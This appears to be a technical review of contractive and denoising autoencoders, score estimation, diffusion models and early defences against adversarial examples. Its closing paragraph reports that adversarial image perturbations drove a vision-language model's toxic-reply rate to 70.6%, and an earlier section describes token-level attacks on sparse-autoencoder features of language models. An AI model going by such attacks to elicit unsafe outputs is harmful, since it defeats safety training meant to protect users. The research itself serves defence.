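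γ × average of ‖J_f(x) − J_f(x + ε)‖²

Here ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each pixel, and γ sets the strength of the term. For small noise, the average is close to σ² times the sum of the squared second derivatives. The term is low only if the encoder is about as flat at the noisy points as at the image. Rifai and colleagues reported that the resulting features were significantly better for initialising deep networks than those from earlier methods.

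Rifai and colleagues showed that penalising the Jacobian at noisy inputs has a similar effect, because it also penalises the Hessian. They tested the combination of noise and the Jacobian penalty on ordinary classifiers without pretraining. The error on MNIST was 1.82% with neither, 1.33% with noise, 1.31% with the penalty and 1.19% with both.

The Hessian term extends the flat region, but by less than one might expect from the noise level. With σ = 0.1, noise on 784 pixels has a typical L2 norm of 2.8, but its component along any single direction is typically 0.1. The noisy samples therefore rarely reach a sharp change in the encoder's output that lies 0.5 away in one particular direction.

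### Do sparse codes contract too?

Rifai and colleagues remarked that sparse autoencoders probably contract strongly without any penalty on the Jacobian, because most of their units are near zero, where a sigmoid is saturated. Recent work on sparsity and robustness only partly supports this idea.

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compared two ways of compressing images before a small classifier. Principal component analysis projects an image onto the directions in which the data vary most. The sparse version restricts each direction to a few pixels, using about 5% of the weights on MNIST. Under a one-step gradient attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary components but stayed above 95% with sparse ones. When the limit was 0.2, accuracy was around 70% with sparse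 components and near chance with ordinary ones. Sparse components also did better under multi-step attacks.

However, the sparsity here is in the weights, and the features need not be near zero. The projection is linear, so saturation plays no part. The sparse projection is also not necessarily more contractive by the 2011 measure, because in Steunou and colleagues' formulation every component has length 1 in both versions, which makes the Frobenius norms equal. The two versions differ in how they respond to many small pixel changes at once. If every pixel changes by 0.1, the output of a component of length 1 can shift by up to 2.8 when its weight is spread evenly over 784 pixels, but by only up to 0.62 when it is spread over 39. This fits the finding that sparsity helped most against changes limited in L-infinity size.

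Sparse activations are closer to what Rifai and colleagues had in mind, but the evidence for them is less favourable. Researchers now train sparse autoencoders on the internal activations of language models, hoping that each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for single-token changes to a text that would alter which features were active. They succeeded in most of their scenarios, often with little effect on the language model's own activations. A feature at zero may have zero slope and still switch on after a small change in the input, and the first-order penalty has the same weakness. These encoders also use activation functions other than the sigmoid. One keeps only the k largest features, so a small change in ranking can replace one feature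 with another.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It inserted sparse autoencoders into language models and found that adversarial inputs computed for the original model transferred less well when the sparsity was stronger. But a transferred attack is a weaker test than one computed against the modified model, and an attack can fail to transfer even if the encoder is not contractive. Sparse activations alone therefore do not guarantee a stable representation.

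### Choosing invariances by hand or from data

A contractive encoder preserves some directions of variation that a classifier needs to ignore, such as the slant of a digit. Almost twenty years before the contractive autoencoder, Simard, Victorri and colleagues showed in *Tangent Prop* (1992) how to build in such an invariance when it is known in advance.

Tangent propagation starts with a transformation such as rotation. The program rotates a training image by a tiny angle, subtracts the original and divides by the angle. The result is a tangent vector, the direction in pixel space in which the image starts to move when it rotates. Training then penalises the derivative of the network's output only in that direction. Small transformations combine almost linearly, so a network that is locally invariant to horizontal and vertical shifts is also locally invariant to diagonal ones.

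An alternative to tangent propagation is to train on transformed copies of the images, but Simard and colleagues argued that learning is then slow because each copy is so similar to the original that it adds little information. On a toy problem with one input and a target function with three flat regions, tangent propagation reached stable performance after 1,300 passes through the training data, compared with 8,000 for training on extra points. They also tested tangent propagation on small sets of handwritten digits, using horizontal and vertical shifts.

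Tangent propagation depends on someone knowing the right transformations. That is easy for digits but hard for, say, maps of soil and elevation. Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues, in *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, took the directions from a contractive autoencoder instead. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a stack of higher-order contractive autoencoders without labels.
2. For each training image, compute the Jacobian of the top layer's features with respect to the pixels, and store the singular vectors with the largest singular values.
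3. Add an output layer and fine-tune the network with labels, penalising the derivatives of its outputs along the stored directions.

The penalty in the last step is

Ω(x) = Σᵤ ‖J_o(x)u‖²

where J_o is the Jacobian of the classifier's outputs and u runs over the stored directions for x. Pretraining thus finds the directions in which the data vary, and fine-tuning makes the classifier ignore them. This is sensible if each class has its own manifold, so that a short step along it rarely changes the class.

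The learned directions for MNIST were mostly small shifts and rotations, and those for CIFAR-10 seemed to change parts of objects. For news articles, represented by word counts, they added or removed related words. On the full MNIST set, a two-layer network had an error of 1.04% after contractive pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the penalty with 15 directions per image reduced the error to 0.81%. The previous record for methods that ignore the pixel layout was 0.95%, the same as the error of a basic convolutional network, which does use the layout.

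The method also helped when few labels were available. Rifai and colleagues pretrained a network with one hidden layer on all the MNIST training images but gave it labels for only some of them. The table shows the test errors in per cent.

| Labelled images | No pretraining | Contractive pretraining | With tangent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.81 | 13.47 | 12.03 |
| 600 | 11.44 | 6.30 | 5.13 |
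| 1,000 | 10.70 | 4.77 | 3.64 |
| 3,000 | 6.04 | 3.22 | 2.57 |

Most of the improvement came from pretraining on the unlabelled images, but the tangent penalty reduced the error further each time. A four-layer version had an error rate of 3.13% on a dataset of forest types, compared with 3.46% for the best earlier method. That dataset had more than 500,000 training examples, and nobody had a list of transformations to supply for it.

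These results are the best evidence that a contractive autoencoder's sensitive directions carry information about the data. In the MNIST comparisons, the pretraining is the same with and without the tangent penalty, so the pretrained features cannot explain the gain. However, Rifai and colleagues did not compare this penalty with one on 15 random directions or on all directions, so some of the improvement could come from smoothing the classifier in general.

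## What denoising and contraction learn about the data

With small Gaussian noise, training an autoencoder to denoise its inputs gives almost the same loss as penalising its derivatives. The same mathematics shows that the network learns to change each input by approximately the score of the data distribution, the gradient of its log-density, which points towards more probable inputs.

### Why noise acts like a derivative penalty

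The link between noise and derivatives was known before either method existed. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) showed that training a network with squared error and adding a small amount of fresh random noise to the input at every step is equivalent to training on clean inputs with an added penalty. The penalty is the noise variance times the sum of the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Tikhonov regularisation is the classical name for smoothness penalties of this kind.

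Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, derived the corresponding formula for denoising autoencoders, which Rifai and colleagues had already given. Let ε be Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each pixel. If ε is small, the reconstruction of the noisy input is close to its linear approximation:

r(x + ε) ≈ r(x) + J_r(x)ε

Putting this into the denoising loss and multiplying out the square gives

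‖x − r(x + ε)‖² ≈ ‖x − r(x)‖² − 2(x − r(x))·J_r(x)ε + ‖J_r(x)ε‖²

The next step is to average over the noise. The middle term disappears, because every noise pattern is as likely as its negative. In the last term, the noise in one pixel is independent of the noise in any other, so the cross products average to zero and each squared entry of the Jacobian is multiplied by σ². This leaves

average of ‖x − r(x + ε)‖² ≈ ‖x − r(x)‖² + σ²‖J_r(x)‖²

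The linear approximation omits the curvature of r. Including the curvature adds the term −σ²(x − r(x))·Δr(x), where Δr(x) is the sum of the second derivatives of r with respect to each pixel. This term is also proportional to σ², so it is negligible only if x − r(x) is small. Alain and Bengio therefore assume that r(x) approaches x as the noise goes to zero. This assumption is reasonable for a wide hidden layer but not for a narrow bottleneck, which cannot reproduce its inputs even without noise.

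Bishop needed only the weaker condition that the network's output is close to the average target for each input, even if the errors on individual examples are large. Training with squared error pushes the output towards that average, so the condition roughly holds at the minimum. He found a similar penalty for cross-entropy, the loss in the 2008 denoising experiments, but with each squared derivative divided by y(1 − y), where y is the output.

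The contractive autoencoder penalises only the encoder, so Alain and Bengio defined the reconstruction contractive autoencoder, which matches denoising more closely. Its loss is exactly the right-hand side of the formula above. Their theorems cover this model and the denoising autoencoder, and apply only loosely to the original contractive autoencoder.

### The correction follows the score

If p is the density of the data, the score at x is ∇log p(x). For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance λ, the log-density is −x²/(2λ) plus a constant, so the score is −x/λ. It points towards the mean, and its magnitude grows with distance from the mean.

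Alain and Bengio's main theorem says that the best possible reconstruction function is

r(x) = x + σ²∇log p(x) + terms that shrink faster than σ²

Subtracting x and dividing by σ² therefore gives an estimate of the score, even though training never computes p and uses only examples, their noisy copies and a squared error.

The theorem assumes what Alain and Bengio call a perfect world, in which the function r can take any smooth form, the data are unlimited, and training finds the exact minimum. The noise must also go to zero, and how small it must be can vary with the point x. The density must be nonzero at x, and the version for the derivative penalty requires a density that is differentiable and positive everywhere.

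In a test of the formula on a one-dimensional density, r could take any value at each of 1,000 points. As σ fell from 1 to 0.06, the denoising and derivative-penalty estimates both approached the true score.

Alain and Bengio trained a denoising autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane. The corrections r(x) − x mostly pointed to the nearest part of the spiral. Halfway between two arms they shrank to zero and changed direction, so the reconstruction error was low where there was no data. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that an input is probable, although earlier work had interpreted it that way. Alain and Bengio trained the model several times and picked two of the best-looking results, so the experiment shows what the method can do rather than what it usually does.

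### An exact formula for any noise level

The formula holds only in the limit of zero noise, but every real denoising autoencoder is trained with a nonzero amount of noise. Replacing p, the density of the clean data, with p_σ, the density of the noisy data (p blurred by the noise), removes the limit.

*Generalized Compressed Sensing for Image Reconstruction with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) gives a short proof. With squared error, the best output for a noisy input x̃ is the average of all the clean inputs that could have produced it, weighted by their probability given x̃. The blurred density is

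p_σ(x̃) = ∫ p(x̃ | x) p(x) dx

where p(x̃ | x) is the Gaussian density of the noise around x. Differentiating this Gaussian with respect to x̃ multiplies it by (x − x̃)/σ², so

σ²∇p_σ(x̃) = ∫ (x − x̃) p(x̃ | x) p(x) dx

Dividing by p_σ(x̃) turns the right-hand side into the average of x − x̃ over the possible clean inputs, which is the best output minus x̃. The result is

r(x̃) = x̃ + σ²∇log p_σ(x̃)

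Statisticians knew this result, usually called Tweedie's formula, long before autoencoders. *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024) traces it to a 1956 paper by Robbins, based on a personal communication from Maurice Tweedie, and to independent work by Miyasawa in 1961.

Pascal Vincent, one of the inventors of the denoising autoencoder, found the connection again in 2011, in *A connection between score matching and denoising autoencoders*. Score matching trains a model ψ(x) to equal the score of the data. The obvious loss is the squared distance between the two, but nobody knows the true score of a set of photographs. As Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, explain, Vincent replaced the unknown target with one that is easy to compute. If x̃ is a noisy copy of the training example x, the score of the noise alone is (x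 − x̃)/σ². He proved that the loss

average of ‖ψ(x̃) − (x − x̃)/σ²‖²

differs from the loss with the true score of p_σ only by a constant, so both have the same minimum. The reason is the one behind Bishop's result. The target is different for each clean example that could have led to x̃, and squared error makes the model learn the average target, which is the score of p_σ.

Writing the reconstruction as r(x̃) = x̃ + σ²ψ(x̃) turns this loss into ‖r(x̃) − x‖²/σ⁴, the denoising loss up to a constant factor. Vincent required ψ to be the gradient of some log-density, which restricts the form of the autoencoder. Alain and Bengio's theorem does not have this restriction, but it holds only in the limit of small noise.

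### A Gaussian example

Suppose the data are two-dimensional and Gaussian, with variance 1 along the first coordinate and 0.0001 along the second. The points form a thin streak 100 times as long as it is wide, so the first coordinate stands in for the data manifold. The noise has variance 0.01, so its standard deviation is a tenth of the data's along the first coordinate and ten times the data's along the second.

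Adding the noise raises the variances to 1.01 and 0.0101. The score of the blurred density is therefore −x₁/1.01 in the first direction and −x₂/0.0101 in the second, and Tweedie's formula gives

r₁ = x₁ − 0.01x₁/1.01 = 0.990x₁

r₂ = x₂ − 0.01x₂/0.0101 = 0.0099x₂

These are the shrinkage factors that Pretorius and colleagues found for linear denoising autoencoders. For Gaussian data, a non-linear denoiser could not do better.

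The derivative penalty leads to the same numbers. Suppose r multiplies a direction with variance λ by a factor a. The average reconstruction error in this direction is λ(1 − a)² and the penalty is σ²a². Their sum is smallest at a = λ/(λ + σ²), which again gives 0.990 and 0.0099. The agreement is exact because a first-order Taylor expansion of a linear function has no error.

Moving an input by 0.1 along the streak moves its reconstruction by 0.099, while moving it the same distance across the streak moves the reconstruction by only 0.001. The network has become insensitive to changes across the manifold but stayed sensitive to changes along it.

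Penalising only the encoder gives a similar result, but the reconstruction factors differ. With one linear hidden unit per direction and a tied weight w, the reconstruction factor is w², and the loss is λ(1 − w²)² + 0.01w². The loss is lowest when the factor is 0.995 along the streak and exactly 0 across it.

The example also shows how small the noise must be for the limit formula in Alain and Bengio's theorem to work. That formula uses the score of the clean data, which gives factors of 1 − 0.01/1 = 0.99 and 1 − 0.01/0.0001 = −99. The first is right, but the second would move a point to the other side of the streak, 99 times as far from its center as it started. The formula works only if the noise is small compared with the data's spread in its thinnest direction. If the data lie exactly on a surface, no noise is small enough, but Tweedie's formula still holds.

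### Where a perfect denoiser expands

For a given noisy point, the possible clean points have variance 0.0099 along the streak and 0.000099 across it. Dividing these variances by the noise variance gives the factors 0.990 and 0.0099 again. Lai and colleagues use Tweedie's formula to show that, in general, the Jacobian of an ideal denoiser equals the covariance of the possible clean inputs given the noisy input, divided by σ². The denoiser is therefore most sensitive in the directions where the clean input remains most uncertain.

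An ideal denoiser can therefore also expand small differences between inputs. If the data consist of two points, −1 and 1, with equal probability, and the noise has variance 0.25, the best denoiser is r(x̃) = tanh(4x̃). Its slope at the data point 1 is about 0.005, so small changes there barely affect the output. At the midpoint 0 the slope is 4, and moving the input from −0.1 to 0.1 moves the output from −0.38 to 0.38. With less noise, the transition is steeper. Contraction around each example thus comes with a sharp change between the examples, which may be where two classes meet.

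### From one noise level to diffusion models

Whether a direction counts as noise depends on the noise level. With noise of variance 1, the best denoiser scales variation along the streak by 0.5 and variation across it by 0.0001. With noise of variance 0.0001, the factors are 0.9999 and 0.5. A network therefore learns the overall shape of the data when trained with strong noise and fine detail when trained with weak noise.

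A diffusion model is a single network trained to denoise images at many noise levels, from almost none to so much that the original is unrecognisable. It takes the noise level as an extra input. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) explains that the network approximates the optimal denoiser at every level, so Tweedie's formula also gives an estimate of the score at each one.

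To generate an image, the program starts from pure random noise and removes it gradually. In the version that Yang Song and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2019, it repeats the step

x ← x + ηψ(x, σ) + √(2η) × fresh Gaussian noise

where ψ(x, σ) is the estimated score at noise level σ and η is a small step size. The score moves the image towards more probable images, and the fresh noise keeps the process from always ending at the nearest peak. After some steps the program lowers σ and continues from where it stopped.

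Lai and colleagues explain why a single noise level is not enough. With little noise, the training examples hardly cover the space between different kinds of images, so the score there is unreliable and sampling can get stuck. With a lot of noise, sampling moves around easily, but the images are blurry. Starting with a lot of noise and then reducing it allows both easy movement and sharp images.

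Vincent's result leads directly to Song and Ermon's model, but diffusion models also have other origins. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed one in 2015 that learned to reverse a gradual random process, and Ho and colleagues developed it in 2020 into a model that predicts the noise in an image. Predicting the noise amounts to denoising, because subtracting the predicted noise gives the clean image. In 2008 the purpose of denoising was to learn features, but users of a diffusion model want the restored image, even when they use it to clean an input before classifying it.

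The Jacobian is still useful for examining these models. In *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026) computed the Jacobian's ten largest eigenvalues for three image generators, using 100 photographs at each of 19 noise levels. Better generators had larger eigenvalues, although the three models' denoising errors were hard to tell apart. By the covariance rule, a larger eigenvalue means more variation in the clean image under the model.

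They also changed the eigenvalues through training. Adding a second small random perturbation to the noisy input penalises the squared Jacobian norm, as in the derivation above. A light penalty left the ten largest eigenvalues unchanged and improved a small model's FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images, from 59.8 to 56.1. A penalty ten times as strong made the images worse than no penalty did. The best FID, 52.4, came from combining the light penalty with a term that increased the response in the directions of the model's own denoising errors. This fits the idea from 2011 that a good model responds strongly to a few directions and weakly to the rest, though these models work on a compressed version of the image rather than on pixels.

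### What the theorems leave open

In these results, p is the density of images without their labels. In the Gaussian example, if a point's class depends on its second coordinate, the denoiser removes 99% of the variation relevant to the class. If the class depends on the first coordinate, the denoiser preserves 99% of any change in it, whether the change is harmless or chosen to cause an error. The score points toward more probable images, whatever their class, which is why a denoiser can turn a damaged 8 into a 3.

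The theorems also describe the reconstruction rather than the representation, so even a perfect estimate of the score doesn't guarantee stable features.

Real networks do not minimise the loss exactly, which is partly fortunate. With a finite training set, the data distribution in the loss is a set of separate points, one for each example, so with very little noise the exact minimiser would map almost every input to its nearest training example. A useful denoiser has to generalise beyond this, and the theorems do not cover how it does so. Encouragingly, *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that, with small noise, even a roughly learned score gives an estimate of the projection onto the manifold that is close to the best any method can guarantee.

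A learned correction may not be the score of any density. *Image Modeling* (2026) notes that an optimal denoiser has a symmetric Jacobian. For the one-layer autoencoder in the spiral experiment, symmetry would require tied weights, but Alain and Bengio got better results with untied weights. Their theorems also cover only additive noise and squared error. They left cross-entropy and masking, which is neither additive nor small, as open problems.

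The gap is more serious far from the data, where training provides almost no examples. In another run on the spiral, with too little noise, Alain and Bengio found that the corrections were accurate near the data but erratic farther out. They warned that such a model could lead a point to a false attractor, where the corrections converge but there is no data. Including some larger noise in training usually solved the problem. Modern models have a similar weakness. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) observes that the score at zero noise is typically poorly trained away from the manifold.

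In high dimensions, an input can be close to the training data and still be unlike anything a denoiser was trained on. For a denoiser trained on MNIST with σ = 0.1, an adversarial change of average size moves the input about 1.7 in one chosen direction, which is 17 standard deviations of the noise. Training noise will practically never move an input that far in that direction, even though the total size of the noise is usually larger than 1.7.

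## The 2014 test: denoising and contraction against adversarial examples

Gu and Rigazio (2014) tried both autoencoder ideas as defences in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, about a year after Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples. They first put a denoising autoencoder in front of a classifier, then added a contractive penalty to the classifier itself.

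Gu and Rigazio trained four networks on MNIST. Two had two hidden layers of 100 or 200 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The third was a classifier on 400 autoencoder features, and the fourth was a convolutional network. To fool the networks, they used the search of Szegedy and colleagues, who tuned c, the weight on the size of the perturbation, for each image. As a shortcut, Gu and Rigazio used one value of c per network, the one that gave the smallest perturbations while still fooling the network about 99% of the time.

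They reported the average distortion, the root-mean-square change per pixel, which gives the L2 size when multiplied by 28. (The formula in their paper omits the square root, but the reported values must include it, since otherwise a distortion of 0.084 would mean a perturbation with almost the same L2 size as the image.) Because they used a single c for all images, some perturbations are larger than necessary, so the averages are better for comparing networks than for estimating exact distances.

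### A denoiser in front of the classifier

Gu and Rigazio began with simpler ways of cleaning the image. Adding noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every layer of the convolutional network corrected only a little over a third of the errors, even when they averaged 20 noisy predictions. They had expected adversarial examples to sit in small pockets of the input space, where a little random noise would move them out, and concluded from this result that the pockets are fairly large. Blurring worked better. On the smallest network, a 5-pixel blur cut the error on adversarial examples from 99.9% to 43.5%, while the error on clean images rose from 1.8% to 2.6%. This suggests that much of the perturbation is fine-grained.

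The denoising autoencoder did much better. It learned to remove Gaussian noise from digits and was never trained on adversarial examples. It reduced the smallest network's error on existing adversarial examples to 5.0% with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and to 10.0% with a standard deviation of 0.5.

A second autoencoder, with three hidden layers, learned to turn adversarial examples back into the original images and to leave clean images alone. It cut the error to 2.3%. It also worked on perturbations computed against other networks, with errors between 2.2% and 9.2% across all combinations.

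The denoiser probably succeeded because the perturbations exploited only the classifier's weaknesses. A direction that strongly affects the classifier need not have a special effect on the denoiser, which can remove the change like any other noise. The distortion of 0.084 was also close to the noise level of 0.1 used in training.

### Attacking both parts together

An autoencoder followed by a classifier is a longer network, and gradients can pass through all of it. Gu and Rigazio therefore computed new perturbations against the whole network, including the autoencoder that served as the defence. Researchers now call this way of testing a defence adaptive evaluation.

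The table shows the error on the old adversarial examples and the average distortion needed for new ones. The last two columns are for the autoencoder trained on adversarial examples.

| Classifier | Old examples, denoising autoencoder (%) | Old examples, autoencoder trained on them (%) | Distortion, classifier alone | Distortion, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0.084 | 0.049 |
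| Two layers of 200 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder features | 11.5 | 2.7 | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0.095 | 0.038 |

So the defence made every system easier to fool for an attacker who knew about it. The convolutional network had the lowest error on clean images but lost the most robustness, with the distortion needed to fool it falling by 60%.

Fooling the smallest classifier took an average change of 0.084 at its own input, but only 0.049 at the autoencoder's input with the autoencoder in front. If the autoencoder reproduced clean images closely, it must have enlarged the change by a factor of roughly 1.7. Even an ideal denoiser can enlarge changes in the regions between examples.

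Gu and Rigazio suggested that the autoencoder had more "blind-spots" because it was trained without the classification objective. Its loss depends on how far each pixel is from its target, so a small reconstruction error that makes the classifier mistake a 3 for an 8 adds no more to the loss than a harmless error of the same size. They concluded that the whole system should be trained together.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because they did not compare the stack with one of the same shape whose two parts had been trained jointly. They reported the same weakness for the denoising autoencoder, without giving a distortion, and thought imperfect training was the likely cause. Better training would probably help only partly, because even an ideal denoiser moves images towards more probable ones, whatever their class. Later defences that clean images with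 stronger generative models have to pass the same adaptive test.

### The Deep Contractive Network

Gu and Rigazio's second defence, the Deep Contractive Network, is an ordinary classifier with a contractive penalty. Let y be the network's output for an image x, and t the correct label. Ideally, they wanted to

minimise the average of L(t, y) + λ‖∂y/∂x‖

where L is the classification loss and ∂y/∂x is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the pixels. This corrects two shortcomings of the contractive autoencoder as a defence. The penalty applies to the output that decides the label, and the labels, rather than the reconstruction error, help determine which directions stay sensitive.

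The ideal penalty was expensive to train with, because it needs derivatives through the entire network. They replaced it with a sum over layers:

minimise the average of L(t, y) + Σⱼ λⱼ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖

Here hⱼ is the output of layer j, h₀ is the image and the last h is y. Each term is the Jacobian norm of one layer, which takes as little computation as in a contractive autoencoder. In a ReLU layer, active units have slope 1 and inactive units have slope 0, so the squared norm reduces to the sum of the squared weights of the active units. The penalty is close to weight decay, except that it skips units that are inactive for the current image. Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested penalising each layer's largest possible stretch.

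| Classifier | Clean error, original (%) | Clean error, with penalty (%) | Distortion, original | Distortion, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.084 | 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder features | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.095 | 0.106 |

The penalty increased the distortion needed to fool each of the four networks by between 8% and 27%. For the smallest network, the average L2 norm of the perturbation grew from about 2.4 to 3.0. The search still found an adversarial example for every image. The error on clean images rose for three of the four networks, including the convolutional network, which made a third more mistakes.

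Wiyatno and colleagues describe the Deep Contractive Network as perhaps one of the earliest defences against adversarial examples. Unlike the autoencoder, it made networks modestly harder to fool when the attacker knew about the defence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it a first step and noted that no model yet resisted such perturbations while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on clean inputs.

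Training with random noise did nearly as well as the penalty. On the network with two layers of 200 units, Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 in every layer raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.099, while the penalty raised it to 0.102. Both gave a clean error of 2.0%. Noise at the input alone gave a distortion of 0.095 and a clean error of 1.8%. Combining the penalty with input noise gave the highest distortion, 0.108, but also the highest clean error, 2.2%.

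The similarity is to be expected, since training with a little noise amounts to penalising derivatives. Gu and Rigazio chose the explicit penalty partly because training with noise needs many passes through the data. But their results give little reason to prefer the penalty for robustness. The difference between 0.099 and 0.102 could easily be chance, as they reported one figure per setting and no variation between training runs.

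### What a layer-by-layer penalty misses

The layer-by-layer penalty can be large for a network that hardly stretches its input at all. Take two linear layers with two units each. The first multiplies its inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10:

A = diag(10, 0.1)

B = diag(0.1, 10)

Each matrix has a Frobenius norm of about 10, so the penalty is about 20 if both λs are 1. But BA is the identity matrix, so the second layer exactly undoes the first, and every change in the input comes out at its original length.

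Training could replace both layers with identity matrices, which would lower the penalty from 20 to 2.8. The network would still compute the same function, so it would be exactly as easy to fool. The penalty can also stay the same when a network is much more sensitive. If both layers are diag(10, 0.1), the penalty is still 20, but the network stretches changes in its first input by a factor of 100, whereas the original network did not stretch changes in any direction.

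Making every layer contract guarantees that the whole network contracts, but it is more restrictive than necessary because it also prevents a layer from amplifying a useful difference that a later layer would scale back. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that their approximation limits the network's capacity, and proposed comparing it with the penalty on the whole network's Jacobian. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) also notes that the layer-wise version tends to reduce test accuracy and is hard to compute efficiently for wide layers. Later researchers penalised the input-output derivatives directly.

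Layer-wise penalties still have supporters for other purposes. In *DREG*, Martnishn (2026) tested a penalty of almost the same form on eight datasets and found that it raised average accuracy from 76.27% to 76.70%. Martnishn argues that a penalty on the input gradient can't detect layers that amplify or distort internally while the network as a whole looks stable. Such layers may matter for training or for the quality of intermediate features, but for adversarial examples, amplification that a later layer cancels doesn't change the final label. Martnishn also cautions against extending the results, which come from noisy labels and noisy signals, to adversarial perturbations.

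### Why random noise is a weak stand-in for the worst case

A single linear unit is enough to explain the gap between random and chosen changes. Suppose the unit has 784 inputs and computes w·x, where w is its weight vector. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 in each pixel has a typical length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Most of it cancels in the sum because the noise in some pixels raises the output and the noise in others lowers it, so the output typically shifts by only 0.1‖w‖.

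An attacker can choose a perturbation of the same length, 2.8, that points entirely in the direction of w. Nothing cancels, so the output shifts by 2.8‖w‖, which is 28 times as much. The ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so the gap is wider for larger images.

Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar argument for the case where the change to each pixel is limited. If the weights have average magnitude m, changing each of n pixels by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They concluded that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples.

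Many real classifiers, though nonlinear, behave much like linear ones near an image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, generalized the linear result to networks whose decision boundaries are nearly flat around the image. Let d be the number of inputs and ρ the distance from the image to the nearest boundary. In a random direction, the distance at which the label changes is of the order of √d × ρ. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found the same scaling for linear classifiers with random weights under both types of noise.

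Fawzi and colleagues also studied partly random perturbations. They searched a random m-dimensional subspace for the smallest perturbation that changed the label. The theory predicts a size of about √(d/m) × ρ. They tested this on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), with m from 1% to 100% of d, and the average sizes were within 10% of the prediction. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as large as an unrestricted attacker does, which may still be hard to see in a photograph.

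The early MNIST results are consistent with this. Szegedy and colleagues fooled two ordinary networks every time with deliberately chosen changes to the images. Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel was larger than those changes but caused no errors on the training images in either network.

The same cancellation makes noise a weak training signal. Once a shift of 0.1‖w‖ no longer affects the label, training on noisy images does little to reduce ‖w‖ further, although a chosen change can still move the output 28 times as far. Random noise would need a standard deviation of 2.8 per pixel to produce a typical shift of 2.8‖w‖, which is nearly three times the range from black to white and would make the digits unreadable.

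An explicit penalty does not have this limit, because λ can be raised without damaging the images. A classifier with ten outputs has at most ten nonzero singular values in its input-output Jacobian, so the Frobenius norm is at most √10, or about 3.2, times the largest singular value. Reducing the norm enough therefore also reduces the worst-case stretch, at least for very small changes around the training images. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) uses this kind of bound to argue that noise training also limits the largest stretch. The argument is correct for small noise, but the bound is looser for functions with many outputs. With 784 inputs and 784 outputs, one function's largest singular value can be 28 times another's even when their Frobenius norms are equal.

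Goodfellow and colleagues tested noise training directly on MNIST. They changed every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that raised the loss, according to a single gradient computation. A network without any defence misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images. Training with random changes of plus or minus 0.25 gave an error of 86.2%, and training with uniform noise between those limits gave 90.4%. When they trained on the chosen changes instead, the error fell to 17.9%. (The last figure is for a one-step attack, and later work found that models trained this way were weaker against attacks with several steps.)

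Gu and Rigazio measured something different, so this result does not contradict theirs, although it looks less favourable to noise. They measured how large a perturbation had to be to cause a misclassification, and noise raised that size from 0.087 to 0.099. Goodfellow and colleagues measured the error at a fixed size of 0.25. Neither the increase from noise nor the slightly larger one from the contractive penalty would change the error much at that size.

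### Noise training in 2025 and 2026

Training with noise still helps against ordinary corruptions, which are not chosen to cause errors. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) alternated between training on clean images and on noisy ones. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, Gaussian noise reduced the average error on corrupted test images from 52.6% to 47.5%. Part of the gain carried over to corruptions other than noise, where the error fell from 47.1% to 43.2%. The error on clean images also fell slightly, from 25.7% to 24.9%.

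The distinction between random noise and adversarial perturbations also appears in models that answer questions about images. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned such models on safety data with noisy images, then measured how often they gave toxic replies to a difficult set of prompts. For a version of InternVL2, the rate was 29.9% with a clean image, 34.5% with Gaussian noise and 70.6% with an adversarial perturbation. Adding a diffusion model as a denoiser before the model lowered the adversarial rate to 33.4%. This is close to Gu and Rigazio's first result, in which a denoiser removed most of the effect of existing perturbations. It does not show how well the system would resist perturbations computed through both the denoiser and the model.

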